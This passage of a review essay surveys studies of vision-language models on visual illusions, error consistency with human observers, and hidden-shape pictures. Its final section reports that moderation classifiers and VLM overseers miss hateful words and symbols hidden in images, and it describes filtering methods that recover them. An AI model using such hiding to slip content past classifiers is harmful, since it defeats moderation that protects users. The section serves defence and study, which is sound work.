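Another change, used in Ullman's pictures, keeps the inducing elements but makes one line actually longer, which changes the correct answer. This is easy to confuse with reversing the fins, which changes how the figure looks but leaves the lines equal.

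### When the true answer changes

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) paired six illusions with versions in which the true answer reverses. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) extended this to 27 illusions of size, colour and orientation, and added matched controls without the elements that cause the illusion. Their framework, VI-Probe, draws each altered figure at ten strengths. They tested 15 models from four families, all released in 2025 or earlier.

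Each picture came with two opposite questions, such as whether two lines were the same length and whether they were different. A model had to answer both correctly to get credit, so it could not score by always saying yes or always saying no. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, gave the same reply to both questions in 47% of pairs.

| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original control | Altered control | R |
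|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5% | 20.9% | 92.1% | 50.2% | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.7% | 23.1% | 89.0% | 30.3% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4% | 14.1% | 74.5% | 10.7% | 0.13 |

GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both average 48.1% accuracy on the illusions, but GPT-5 gets the original figures right and almost all the altered ones wrong, while Haiku does about equally well on both.

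The last column is the illusion multiplier. It compares the change in accuracy on the illusions with the change on the controls:

R = |original illusion − altered illusion| / |original control − altered control|

GPT-5's accuracy drops by 91.72 − 4.45 = 87.27 points on the illusions and by 96.55 − 52.24 = 44.31 points on the controls. R is therefore 87.27 / 44.31 = 1.97, so altering the true answer lowers GPT-5's accuracy almost twice as much when the inducing elements are present.

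Sun and colleagues conclude that GPT-5's memory overrides what is in the picture. GPT-5 answered "equal" for nearly every figure with inducing elements, which is the textbook answer for such figures. A human-like illusion can't explain this, because it would have made GPT-5 call the equal lines in the original figures unequal.

Memory doesn't fully explain GPT-5's errors, because it also failed on nearly half of the altered controls, which contain no illusion. Some of the alterations may have been small, since people reliably noticed them only above a certain strength. But GPT-5's accuracy on the controls fell from about 70% to 25% as the alterations got stronger, which is hard to explain if stronger alterations are easier to see. The difference between its accuracy on the altered controls (52.2%) and on the altered illusions (4.5%) is a better estimate of what the inducing elements add to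 the problem than the full 87-point drop.

Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 have an R of about 1, which the researchers interpret as competition between perception and memory. They take Haiku's low score as a sign that it relies on the picture, but they attribute the Qwen models' scores, which are all below 1, to weak visual processing.

R alone can't support these diagnoses. Haiku and Qwen2.5-VL-3B both have a low R, but Haiku detects most of the real differences in the controls and Qwen2.5-VL-3B misses nearly all of them. The averages also combine very different results for individual illusions. When the Müller-Lyer figure was altered so that its lines really differed in length, Opus was right 88% of the time without the fins and 3% with them. Sonnet was right 94% and 1% of the time. On this illusion, both look at least as dependent on memory as GPT-5. Qwen3-VL-235B, by contrast, scored 99%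 on the altered Müller-Lyer figures, but 0% on the altered Ebbinghaus figures.

Sun and colleagues also showed some models only the inducing elements of the illusions. GPT-5 consistently answered that the two orange circles of the Ebbinghaus figure were the same size, although the picture contained no orange circles. This is hard to explain except by recall or a default answer of "same". The Claude and Qwen models never gave this answer consistently.

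### Telling a model to look

Sun and colleagues then instructed the models to ignore prior knowledge and judge only by what was visible. The effect on GPT-5's accuracy on size illusions was dramatic:

| Picture | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Original illusion | 98.4% | 14.1% |
| Altered illusion | 2.0% | 66.0% |
| Original control | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Altered control | 59.9% | 65.4% |

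They describe this as a switch between recalling an answer and analysing the picture. GPT-5 could evidently detect many of the real differences, since its accuracy on the altered illusions rose to the level of the controls. But if it were only analysing the picture, it should not fail on the original figures, where the lines or circles are equal.

The controls show that the instruction didn't simply make GPT-5 call everything different. It still recognised equal sizes when the inducing elements were absent, and usually called them unequal only when those elements were present. An observer subject to the illusion would do the same. A model could also do this if it recognised the figure and rejected the answer it remembered, because the prompt told it to distrust its knowledge. VI-Probe can't separate these explanations because its questions cover whether two things are equal but not which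 one looks larger.

Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding*, took a more practical approach in a competition based on the same problem. For most types of illusion, they edited the picture to weaken the effect before giving it to Claude Opus 4.6. For size illusions, they isolated the two targets and laid one over the other, so that any difference showed up as a ring. With a special prompt for each type of illusion and a majority vote over five answers, the system scored 90.5% on 630 pictures. This suggests that the model can usually report a difference that is plain in the picture. But the editing does much of the visual comparison for the model, and for the Müller-Lyer figures, which they left unedited, the prompt told the model to answer "equal" unless the difference was dramatic.

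### How a figure looks and how it measures

VI-Probe's questions cover only physical facts. *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026) also includes questions about appearance. Watanabe drew 25 illusions in three conditions: the normal illusion, the same illusion with the inducing elements reversed, and a control without those elements. Each illusion had four drawings per condition, for a total of 300 pictures.

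The "ladder" is a series of eight versions of the same question. The neutral version asks which line looks longer, and another asks which line is actually longer. The other six also ask which line looks longer, but add a false fact, a warning not to be fooled, a statement that the figure is an illusion, the kind of illusion, its name or the true answer. Watanabe put all eight versions to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with extended thinking off and on. With three wordings and 16 repetitions, this produced 460,800 answers.

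| Model and setting | Illusion answers about physical fact | Illusion answers about appearance, after being told the truth | Illusions whose effect followed the stimulus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, thinking off | 13% | 71% | 6 of 25 |
| Haiku, thinking on | 3% | 81% | 14 of 25 |
| Sonnet, thinking off | 0.4% | 89% | 13 of 25 |
| Sonnet, thinking on | 0.6% | 87% | 16 of 25 |

Answers that matched the illusion nearly disappeared when the question was about physical fact and returned when it was about appearance. Naming the illusion or stating the truth made no difference, much as people still see an illusion when they know about it. Only the warning reduced these answers.

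But the second column exaggerates the effect. A prompt that says two lines are equal and then asks which looks longer "even so" practically invites the model to pick one. Watanabe therefore ignored the "same" answers and calculated a direction measure from the rest:

D = n_ill / (n_ill + n_other)

where n_ill is the number of answers that name the side favoured by the illusion and n_other the number that name the opposite side, over the normal and reversed drawings together. Suppose that the top line should look longer in 100 normal trials and the bottom line in 100 reversed trials. A model that always answers "top" gives 100 illusion answers and 100 others, so its D is 0.5. A model that switches to "bottom" when the fins swap places has a D of 1.

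Like the shape bias score, D can be based on very few answers, so Watanabe counted an illusion as stimulus-driven only if at least 10% of all answers named a side.

With thinking on, Sonnet's average D was 0.81 for the neutral question and 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.96) after being told the truth. For the Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus figures, D was 1.00. Haiku without thinking averaged only 0.55 after being told the truth, so its many illusion answers mostly didn't depend on where the inducing elements were.

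An illusion's fame alone doesn't predict the result. In the Ponzo figure, two equal lines lie between converging rails, and people see the line nearer to where the rails would meet as longer. The Ponzo illusion is one of the best known, but Sonnet's D was close to 0.5. A memorised answer such as "the top line" would produce this score, because it would be right for the normal drawings and wrong for the reversed ones.

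Watanabe falsely told the models that the line opposite the illusion was slightly longer, then asked which looked longer. On control pictures, when Sonnet named a side, it chose the one the prompt had called longer about 84% of the time. On the illusions, it mostly named the illusion side instead, so it wasn't just repeating the prompt.

These results make it unlikely that Sonnet's answers come only from stored pictures, a preference for one side or the wording of the question, but the model could still be using a learned rule. It could have read that a line looks longer when its fins spread outwards, and then named whichever line has those fins. It would have to see the fins to do this, but not represent the line as longer. Watanabe acknowledges that the models may have learned how people describe these figures, and that the data can't settle the question.

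The answers about physical fact are also less informative than they seem, because Sonnet could have answered "same" for the illusions from memory, as GPT-5 apparently did in VI-Probe. In every drawing with inducing elements, the illusion answer was physically false. The only real differences, of 10%, were in control pictures. Sonnet identified the larger side in at least 99% of these, so it can make such comparisons in a plain picture.

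### The Kanizsa triangle

Twelve of Watanabe's illusions call for a yes or no, such as whether lines look parallel or a pattern seems to move. For these, the measure is the stimulus effect:

Δ = share of illusion answers on the illusions − share of the same answer on the controls

For five figures, the models gave the illusion answer even on the controls: the Fraser spiral, the Kanizsa triangle, the Pinna-Brelstaff rings, the Ouchi pattern and the rotating snakes. The snakes were a partial exception. The models said the control snakes rotated too, but when asked which way, Sonnet with thinking on almost always chose the direction predicted by the order of light and dark areas (D = 0.99). Haiku named the same direction regardless of the order.

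The Kanizsa triangle is the illusion most directly relevant to global shape. When the wedges cut out of its three black discs face inwards, people see a white triangle that looks brighter than its surroundings, although it is exactly as bright as the background (*Abutting Grating Illusion*, 2022). As a control, Watanabe turned the wedges outwards, which removes the cue for the white triangle. The models still reported a triangle in 90% to 100% of their answers. Sonnet reported one more often for the controls than for the real figure (Δ = −0.45 for the neutral question with thinking on).

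A VLM that reports a triangle in the real Kanizsa figure may therefore have recognised the three notched discs and recalled the usual description, without closing the gaps between the discs. In a check before the main experiment, summaries of the models' thinking included the illusion's name and typical answer before the models replied. Still, a "yes" on the control isn't absurd, because the three discs mark the corners of a triangle. Watanabe didn't test people, so we don't know how often they would say "yes" to the same picture.

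In the grouping experiments, some masked autoencoders responded differently to the illusory triangle depending on whether the discs lined up. An image encoder could therefore contain a real signal of closure that the language model does not use, giving a familiar description instead. A VLM's answers would have to change when the wedges are rotated to show that it uses the signal.

### A figure the models did not know

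One way to limit recall is to use an illusion that wasn't described in the models' training data. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues, 2026) uses a little-known figure in which a circle at the lower left contains a short sloping line. Eleven dots run down the right edge, and the line, if extended, would hit the top one. Most people choose a dot much lower down, and only six of 131 participants chose the correct one.

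None of the four models in a recognition test named the figure in any of 80 trials, although three of them usually recognised classical illusions. Five models, two of which had also taken the recognition test, then answered the same questions as the human participants. In separate trials, they gave the dot's position counted from the top (Q₁) and from the bottom (Q₂). The size of the error is

illusion index = ((Q₁ − 1) + (11 − Q₂)) / 2

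which is 0 for the correct dot and 10 for the opposite end of the column.

| | Average position from top | Average position from bottom | Illusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 11 | 0 |
| People | 4.65 | 6.36 | 4.15 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 5.22 | 5.40 | 4.91 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 4.78 | 4.86 | 4.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.30 | 3.97 | 5.17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7.10 | 5.00 | 6.04 |
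| GPT-5.5 Instant | 8.03 | 2.48 | 7.78 |

All five models erred in the same direction as people. Watanabe and colleagues suggest that models learn general human biases from how people describe and label images. For example, people tend to see nearly horizontal lines as closer to horizontal than they are, and a model could learn this bias without encountering this figure. The bias would still come from human descriptions, but not from memory of a particular illusion.

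A simpler explanation for three of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and both Qwen models, is that their answers may come less from misperceiving the line than from a tendency to choose certain numbers. They gave nearly the same number from either end. An observer with one dot in mind should usually give two different numbers, since the fourth dot from the top, for example, is the eighth from the bottom. A model that ignored the picture and always answered with the same number *n* would score ((*n* − 1) + (11 − *n*)) / 2 = 5, and these three scored between 4.91 and 5.17.

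This explanation doesn't fit Gemini, whose two answers point to the same dot, or GPT-5.5 Instant, whose answers point to the lower part of the column whichever end it counts from. But both made larger errors than people. Also, because the correct dot is at the very top, any error has to be in the same direction as people's. The researchers recommend using figures with the correct dot in the middle, which would show whether the direction of the error is meaningful.

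The study's evidence from inside the model is more informative. Linear probes on Qwen2.5-VL-32B's image encoder recovered the line's angle with an average error of about 2°, and the dot the line pointed to with an error of less than one dot. The model's answers were off by four to six dots. As with the slanted surfaces covered with dots, the encoder had captured information that didn't reach the answer.

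To find where the information was lost, the researchers applied the model's final output step to each layer of the language model, which shows what it would answer if processing stopped there. In the middle layers, "1" was the leading answer, with a probability of up to about 50%. Later layers replaced it with a spread of numbers centred on 5. They conclude that the model finds the right dot and then overwrites that answer. However, "1" was the right answer in every trial, so the model might have defaulted to it for questions about position instead of estimating from the line. In a control sentence about the number five, the middle layers favoured "5", so the model doesn't default to "1" for every prompt. A figure with a different correct dot would be a much better test.

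Rewording the prompt barely helped. Qwen's average answer was the 5.45th dot with the ordinary prompt, 5.35 when the prompt called the figure an illusion, and 5.20 when it asked the model to ignore prior knowledge. Another 390 introductions, such as ones that cast the model as a sniper or an octopus, didn't move the average towards the right dot. Only revealing the answer brought it close, to 1.35. This resembles an illusion that persists even when the viewer knows about it, but a habit of answering with the same number would be just as hard to change by prompting.

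### Seeing and remembering together

An answer can depend on both the picture and prior knowledge. *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues, 2026) shows this with the duck-rabbit and 50 new ambiguous pictures. These aren't strictly illusions, because no single answer is true, but they let researchers vary the image and the wording separately.

The experiments mainly used five small VLMs from the LLaVA family. All five favoured the duck when the duck-rabbit was upright and the rabbit when it was rotated slightly. In 37 to 44 of the new pictures, depending on the model, the preferred animal also switched at a particular angle, much as it does for people. It didn't switch in control pictures that showed two separate animals. Memory of a famous figure can't explain the switch in the new pictures, because the models hadn't seen them before.

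Adding "It's Easter" to the wording made the answer "rabbit" more likely, as it does with people. But when the picture showed only a duck, such hints had almost no effect. Prior knowledge mainly influenced the choice when the picture supported both animals. GPT-5, by contrast, judged the size of circles that weren't there.

### Two different failings

A model can share a human illusion and still notice that a picture has changed, or miss the change without sharing the illusion.

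If a model reports that one of two equal Müller-Lyer lines *looks* longer, it agrees with people, which may be useful. Shinozaki and colleagues point out that such a model could identify which circle a person means by "the larger red circle". The model is mistaken if it also treats the line as though it *is* longer. Ullman notes that perhaps nobody wants a self-driving car to make the same misjudgements as people, but people at least know roughly when to expect them.

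A model that calls two lines equal after one has been visibly lengthened makes an error that a person looking at the picture would not. GPT-5's results on VI-Probe are the best evidence of this error. They provide little evidence about whether GPT-5 shares human illusions, because most of the questions could be answered from memory and none asked how the figures looked. The instruction ladder provides good evidence that Sonnet 5.5's descriptions of appearance follow the inducing elements, but it doesn't test whether the model would notice a real difference while those elements are present.

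A better test would combine the two designs by showing figures with fins on equal and unequal lines, reversing the fins in half of them, and asking both which line looks longer and which is longer. A model that relied on the textbook answer would call the lines equal even when they weren't. A model that shared the illusion without using the textbook answer should misjudge the physical lengths too, and its errors should shrink gradually as the real difference outgrew the effect of the fins. A model that measured the lines accurately and knew how people see them would get both questions right. Shinozaki and colleagues used a similar design, but with only 28 genuine illusions and models from 2024. Nobody seems to have run the full version on the leading models of 2026.

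## Making the same mistakes as people

People make mistakes on ordinary pictures as well as on illusions. If a model recognises objects the way people do, it should tend to fail on the same pictures. Accuracy alone can't show this, because two observers who each name 95 of 100 pictures correctly might fail on five completely different pictures.

### Measuring shared mistakes

Counting how often a model and a person are both right or both wrong doesn't solve the problem, because two accurate observers agree on most pictures by chance. The two observers above agree on at least 90 of the 100 pictures, even if they never share a mistake. *Error consistency* corrects for this. It applies Cohen's kappa (κ), a standard measure of agreement, to right and wrong answers:

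expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. Suppose that a model is right on 80% of pictures and a person on 75%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 0.80 × 0.75 = 60% of pictures and both are wrong on 0.20 × 0.25 = 5%, so they agree on 65% by chance. If they actually agree on 79%, then κ = (0.79 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.40. For 100 pictures, only one set of counts fits these figures:

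| | Expected by chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 67 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 12 |
| Only the model right | 20 | 13 |
| Only the person right | 15 | 8 |

The model and the person share 12 mistakes instead of 5. A κ of 0 means they share no more mistakes than chance would produce, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures.

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, offer a more intuitive way to read κ. They imagine a model that copies some of the person's results, right or wrong, and otherwise succeeds or fails independently. When the model and the person are equally accurate, κ is the share of results the model copies. In the example, where their accuracies differ slightly, that share is about 37%.

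A difference in accuracy also limits κ. At accuracies of 80% and 75%, one observer must be right and the other wrong on at least 5% of pictures, so κ can't exceed 0.86. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) points out that error consistency also doesn't distinguish between different wrong answers. If a person calls a bear a dog and a model calls it an oven, that counts as agreement.

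### How far people agree with one another

People don't all fail on the same pictures, so a κ of 1 is not a sensible target for a model. Researchers usually compare models with the human-human ceiling, which is the average κ between pairs of people who saw the same pictures. A model at the ceiling agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another.

"Ceiling" is a slightly misleading name, because a model can exceed it. Each person makes some mistakes that others don't, so a model that follows the majority can agree with individuals more than they agree with one another. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) calculated the highest average κ that any model could reach with people on a widely used collection of altered pictures. It was 0.674, while people averaged 0.43 with one another.

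### The first comparisons

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced error consistency (κ) to compare people with networks. They reused the answers of the ten people in the original cue-conflict experiment and counted the shape category as correct. People had an average κ of 0.331 with one another, but only 0.068 with ResNet-50. The CNNs agreed with each other far more. ResNet-50 had a κ of 0.711 with CORnet-S, even though CORnet-S is modelled on the primate visual system. The paper concludes that people and CNNs very probably use different strategies.

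Part of this gap comes from the difference in accuracy. People named the shape in about 78% of the images and ResNet-50 in 18%. At those accuracies, κ can't exceed about 0.12, so 0.068 is more than half the maximum. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) also attributes some of the low consistency to differences in accuracy. ResNet-50 does differ from people in how often it names the shape, but the shape bias score had already shown that, and κ could add little information with such a low maximum.

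A much larger follow-up, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. The best models matched or beat people's accuracy on most of the sets, but their mistakes still differed from people's. Training on far more images often narrowed this gap. When Klein and colleagues added confidence intervals to these results, the gap between people and models held up, but many of the differences between models did not.

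The ranking also depends on how hard the pictures are. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) regrouped the same data by how much each alteration reduced human accuracy. Their comparison also considered whether a model and a person chose the same wrong category. CNNs made more humanlike mistakes than ViTs when the alterations were mild, but less humanlike ones when they were severe. CLIP and BLIP, which learned from images with text, did well at both levels. No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with one another.

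### Forty-five models and four tasks

That changed with newer commercial models, at least on one task. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 15 image encoders, seven small open VLMs and 23 closed models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families. They took all the human data from earlier studies:

- *Silhouettes.* The model names 80 black silhouettes, choosing from 16 categories. The human answers come from the ten people in the cue-conflict study, who also saw silhouettes.
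- *Odd colour out.* The model sees three colours from a standard chart palette and picks the one least like the others. There are 120 sets, and the reference is a table of similarities based on judgements by 20 online workers.
- *Counting coloured series.* The model counts the groups of same-coloured dots in 40 scatterplots. There are no individual human answers for this task, only published estimates that people can handle about 6 to 12 colours at once.
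- *Odd object out.* The model sees three photographs of objects and picks the one least like the others. There are 500 sets, and the reference is the most common human choice.

The VLMs answered in words. For the encoders, the researchers compared internal vectors or trained a simple formula to read out the answer.

On the silhouettes, people were right 71.9% of the time, and 34 of the 45 models did better. Only four models, all closed frontier models, reached the human-human ceiling of κ = 0.489. The other 30 models that beat people's accuracy had a median κ of 78% of the ceiling. This table shows the four models that reached the ceiling and some others for contrast.

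| | Accuracy | κ with people | Gave people's most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 | 86.5% |
| CLIP (encoder) | 75.0% | 0.453 | 73.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B (open VLM) | 70.0% | 0.452 | 66.2% |
| SigLIP (encoder) | 83.8% | 0.365 | 75.0% |
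| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.2% | 0.329 | 68.8% |

The last column gives information that κ does not. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right answer for 62 silhouettes and people's most common answer for 65, so it must have shared people's most common answer on at least three silhouettes where that answer was wrong. Opus 4.7 gave the right answer for 65 and people's most common answer for 55, so it was right on at least ten silhouettes where the most common human answer was wrong. The newer model is less like people partly because it recognises things that they miss. A low κ is therefore not always a defect, and a high κ also means that a model misses what people miss.

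Being human-like on one task is a poor guide to being human-like on the others. Rank correlations between tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62, where 1 would mean that two tasks put the models in the same order. DINOv2 was the best encoder on colours (70.0%) but average on odd objects (43.2%), while CLIP was the best on odd objects (49.8%) and unremarkable on colours (50.8%). BEiT recognised the fewest silhouettes of any model but was the best at counting series (92.5%). The counting task is the weakest evidence about human likeness because it has no individual human answers for comparison. No family's accuracy varied with the number of colours in the way estimated for people.

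The small open VLMs did worst on both odd-one-out tasks. Always answering "1" would match people on 39% of the object sets, and none of the seven VLMs did better than that. On the colour sets, only three beat the equivalent score of 35%. Athreya and Malladi conclude that little of the grouping in the image encoders reaches the VLMs' answers. For example, LLaVA-1.5-7B has a CLIP encoder but matched people on only 32.2% of the object sets, while a different version of CLIP, tested on its own, matched them on 49.8%.

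This fits the pattern in the slanted-surface and illusion experiments, where the encoder contained information that the answer didn't reflect. But the encoders received the three pictures separately, whereas a VLM had to find them in a single numbered image, compare them and reply with the right number. Several of the small VLMs chose nearly the same position every time, which suggests they may have failed at the format rather than at grouping. On silhouettes, which a model only has to name, LLaVA-1.5-7B had almost the same κ as CLIP.

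### Eighty silhouettes

The division between four models and the rest is less certain than it may seem, because this test has only 80 pictures. Klein and colleagues found in simulations that the 95% confidence interval for κ still spans about 0.2 with 400 pictures, and they recommend at least 1,000. Comparing a model with ten people instead of one averages out some of the noise in the human answers but doesn't add any pictures.

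GPT-5.4-Pro exceeds the ceiling by only 0.004, and one different answer on a silhouette that nine out of ten people recognised would change its κ by about 0.02. Its score also excludes six silhouettes for which it gave no usable answer. Ten other models, including CLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B, are less than 0.05 below the ceiling. With noisy scores for 45 models, the highest scores are probably partly due to luck. Claude Opus 4.6 has the strongest case for human-level consistency, but even its interval includes the ceiling, and Athreya and Malladi describe the result as parity with people, not superiority.

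The ceiling is an average over pairs of people, whose κ ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. To check whether a model gains an unfair advantage from being compared with the whole group, the researchers scored each person against the other nine in the same way. The average was 0.487, almost identical to the ceiling. The most typical person scored 0.616, slightly above Opus 4.6.

In the accuracy comparison, people saw each silhouette for a fifth of a second, while the models had no such limit. Although 34 models beat people under these conditions, they might not beat people who had longer to look.

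### What shared mistakes say about mechanism

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues used two sorting algorithms, Quicksort and Mergesort, to illustrate the limits of their measure. Both turn any list into the same sorted list, but by different steps. Similarly, they argue that similar errors are necessary but not sufficient evidence that two observers use the same strategy.

Even "necessary" may be too strong when observers are noisy. Two of the ten people had a κ of only 0.150 with each other, though their visual systems presumably work in much the same way. Lapses of attention and brief glimpses can make people fail on different pictures. A low κ between a model and a person is therefore only weak evidence that they see differently, unless people agree well with one another on the same pictures.

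A high κ is also ambiguous because some pictures are easy or hard for almost any observer. Some silhouettes contain too little information to recognise, and others have an unmistakable part. A model that relied on local contours could therefore succeed and fail on many of the same pictures as people. The Configural Shape Score addresses this problem. Athreya and Malladi say explicitly that agreement in behaviour doesn't imply a human-like mechanism. They also classify silhouette recognition as a test of closure, but the silhouettes are solid shapes whose outlines have no gaps to close.

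An experiment by Wolff and colleagues shows how much κ can change without retraining the model. They slightly blurred the test pictures before showing them to a large open version of CLIP. Its average κ with people, who had seen the sharp pictures, rose from 0.28 to 0.37, and its shape bias rose from 60% to 96%, the same as people's. Its accuracy fell from 78% to 72%, also the same as people's.

The researchers suggest that blurring removes the fine detail that people can't pick up in a fifth of a second, so the model and the people work from similar information. Matching the accuracies may also have helped, since it raises the maximum possible κ. On either explanation, much of the original gap came from the detail in the model's input rather than from how the network processed it.

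### Agreement about what is similar

Another common measure is agreement with human judgements of similarity, usually tested with the odd-one-out task, in which people choose the picture least like the other two. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) uses 4.7 million of these choices, covering pictures of 1,854 objects from the public THINGS collection. Researchers compare a network's internal vectors for the three pictures and count the one outside the most similar pair as the network's choice. The score is the share of sets in which the network and the person choose the same picture, and guessing gives about 33%. Researchers also use these human judgements to train models, as in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024).

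Unlike silhouette recognition, this task has no correct answer. Given a hammer, a nail and a pencil, one person might reject the pencil because the other two are used together, and another might reject the hammer because the other two are thin and pointed. Because people disagree, no model could match more than about 67% of individual choices, according to *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022). The most common choice is easier to predict, and Athreya and Malladi put the practical limit for matching it at 86.3%.

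The task therefore measures which properties a model treats as important, and these include an object's use and category as well as its shape. A model can do well on it and badly on error consistency, or the reverse:

| | Silhouette accuracy | Silhouette κ | Matched people's odd object |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.5% | 0.536 | 39.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 69.6% | 0.292 | 54.6% |

GPT-5.4 has the second-highest κ of all 45 models, but on odd objects it does no better than a model that always answers "1". GPT-5 Nano, a much smaller model, is well below the ceiling on silhouettes but has the second-highest score on odd objects. With 500 sets, the margin of error for that score is only about 4 percentage points, too small to explain the difference between the two models. The cause is less clear. GPT-5.4 may judge similarity by different properties than people do, or it may have handled the numbered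 picture badly. GPT-5.4-Pro scored 53.8% on the same sets.

Other measures of similarity to human vision also disagree. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) compared 69 measures of similarity to human or animal vision across 80 models and found an average correlation between measures of only 0.198. In a smaller set of 42 models, agreement with people on which object is the odd one out correlated more strongly with how well a model predicted activity in the first visual area of the brain than with error consistency or the other behavioural measures. Some models ranked among the most human-like on one measure and among the least human-like on another.

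## What content classifiers and overseers miss

What a model overlooks matters when it checks images in place of a person, as a content classifier or overseer does. Some pictures look like an ordinary scene up close but show a large word or symbol when the viewer steps back or squints. *Now You See the Hate* (Chen and Soydaner, 2026) cites earlier results on pictures that hide hateful content in this way. The best of six moderation classifiers caught about a quarter of them, and the best of nine VLMs about a tenth. Four of the six classifiers also missed more than half of the same words and symbols when they were in plain view, so shape perception doesn't explain all of the failures.

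### Why models overlook a large shape

Harmless characters make it easier to study the perceptual part of the problem. Tu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SMSP*, tested six VLMs and ten people on pictures that hide digits, letters and Chinese characters. Some of the backgrounds are realistic scenes and others are patterns such as gratings. On plain white, the models read between 88% and 98% of the same characters. On the realistic scenes, none of them averaged more than 5.2%, while people averaged 99.0%. The patterned backgrounds were a little easier for most of the models, depending on the size of the characters:

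| | Large characters | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| GLM-4.5V | 1.3% | 26.3% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.7% | 17.1% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.6% | 11.4% | 48.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1% | 2.9% | 26.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.4% | 1.7% | 0.3% |

Most of the models did far worse on large characters than on small ones, though a viewer who takes in the whole picture should find the large ones at least as easy. If the models depend on links between nearby patches, that would explain the gap, because a small character fits into a few neighbouring patches while a large one extends across the picture. The size groups also contain different characters, and the large ones were somewhat harder even on plain white. But every model read at least 75% of the large characters on plain white, so the choice of characters can't explain scores of 1% to 3%.

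Tu and colleagues blame the fine detail in the background, which they say draws the model's attention away from the character. In pictures with plain characters, nearly all the parts that received the most attention in a CLIP encoder lay on the character. With hidden characters the share was 59.6%, and it rose to 73.7% as the researchers filtered out more of the fine detail.

The explanation is plausible, but the filter changes the picture as well as the attention. Blurring removes detail that could compete with the character at any stage of processing, so attention may just go to the remaining contrast. A better test would change the attention without changing the picture.

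*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Hemmat, Davies and colleagues, 2024) found the same weakness with other shapes. Its benchmark, IllusionBench (unrelated to the IllusionBench+ of the illusion studies), hides objects, logos and icons in scenes such as a medieval village. VLMs tended to name the scene instead of the shape, and worked examples in the prompt didn't reliably help. CLIP failed too, even when the researchers trained a simple readout on its internal vectors. It succeeded after they trained the encoder itself on such pictures, and what it learned carried over to new kinds of scene, so the failure isn't a fixed property of the architecture.

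### Filtering the picture first

People don't always see the hidden character at once either. Tu and colleagues noticed that their participants first looked at the background detail, then squinted or moved away from the screen. SMSP, short for Strategy of Multi-Scale Perception, imitates this without retraining the model:

1. A low-pass filter removes fine detail and keeps the gradual changes in brightness and colour, as squinting does.
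2. The program shrinks the filtered picture and places it in the middle of a white canvas, as if the viewer had moved back.
3. It repeats both steps at several strengths, because strong filtering brings out a large character but destroys a small one. The VLM receives these versions together with the original.

Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 13.0% to 84.0%. A single filter reached only 30% on the patterned backgrounds and 45% on the realistic scenes, while SMSP, which uses several filter strengths, reached 87% and 77%. Asking the model to reason step by step changed its accuracy by less than one point. The model can evidently recognize the characters once the competing detail is removed. Consistent with this, a slight blur made CLIP's mistakes on ordinary objects more like people's.

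Chen and Soydaner's system, Adaptive View Retrieval, learns which filter to trust for each picture. It also has a library of known hateful words and symbols, and works as follows:

1. It makes seven views of the picture. These are the original, a version with stronger contrast, a version that traces edges and closes small gaps in them, three versions that separate figure from ground, and a heavily blurred version.
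2. It makes the same seven views of every entry in the library.
3. A CLIP encoder, which stays unchanged, turns each view into a vector. Small trained networks then adjust the vectors so that a picture and its matching entry come out similar.
4. A trained gate gives each view a weight, depending on the picture. The weights add up to 1.
5. The system compares the picture with each library entry, view by view, and picks the entry with the highest score.
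6. A separate small network decides whether the picture is harmful.

The score for library entry *j* is

S_j = τ × Σ α_k (z_k · t_jk)

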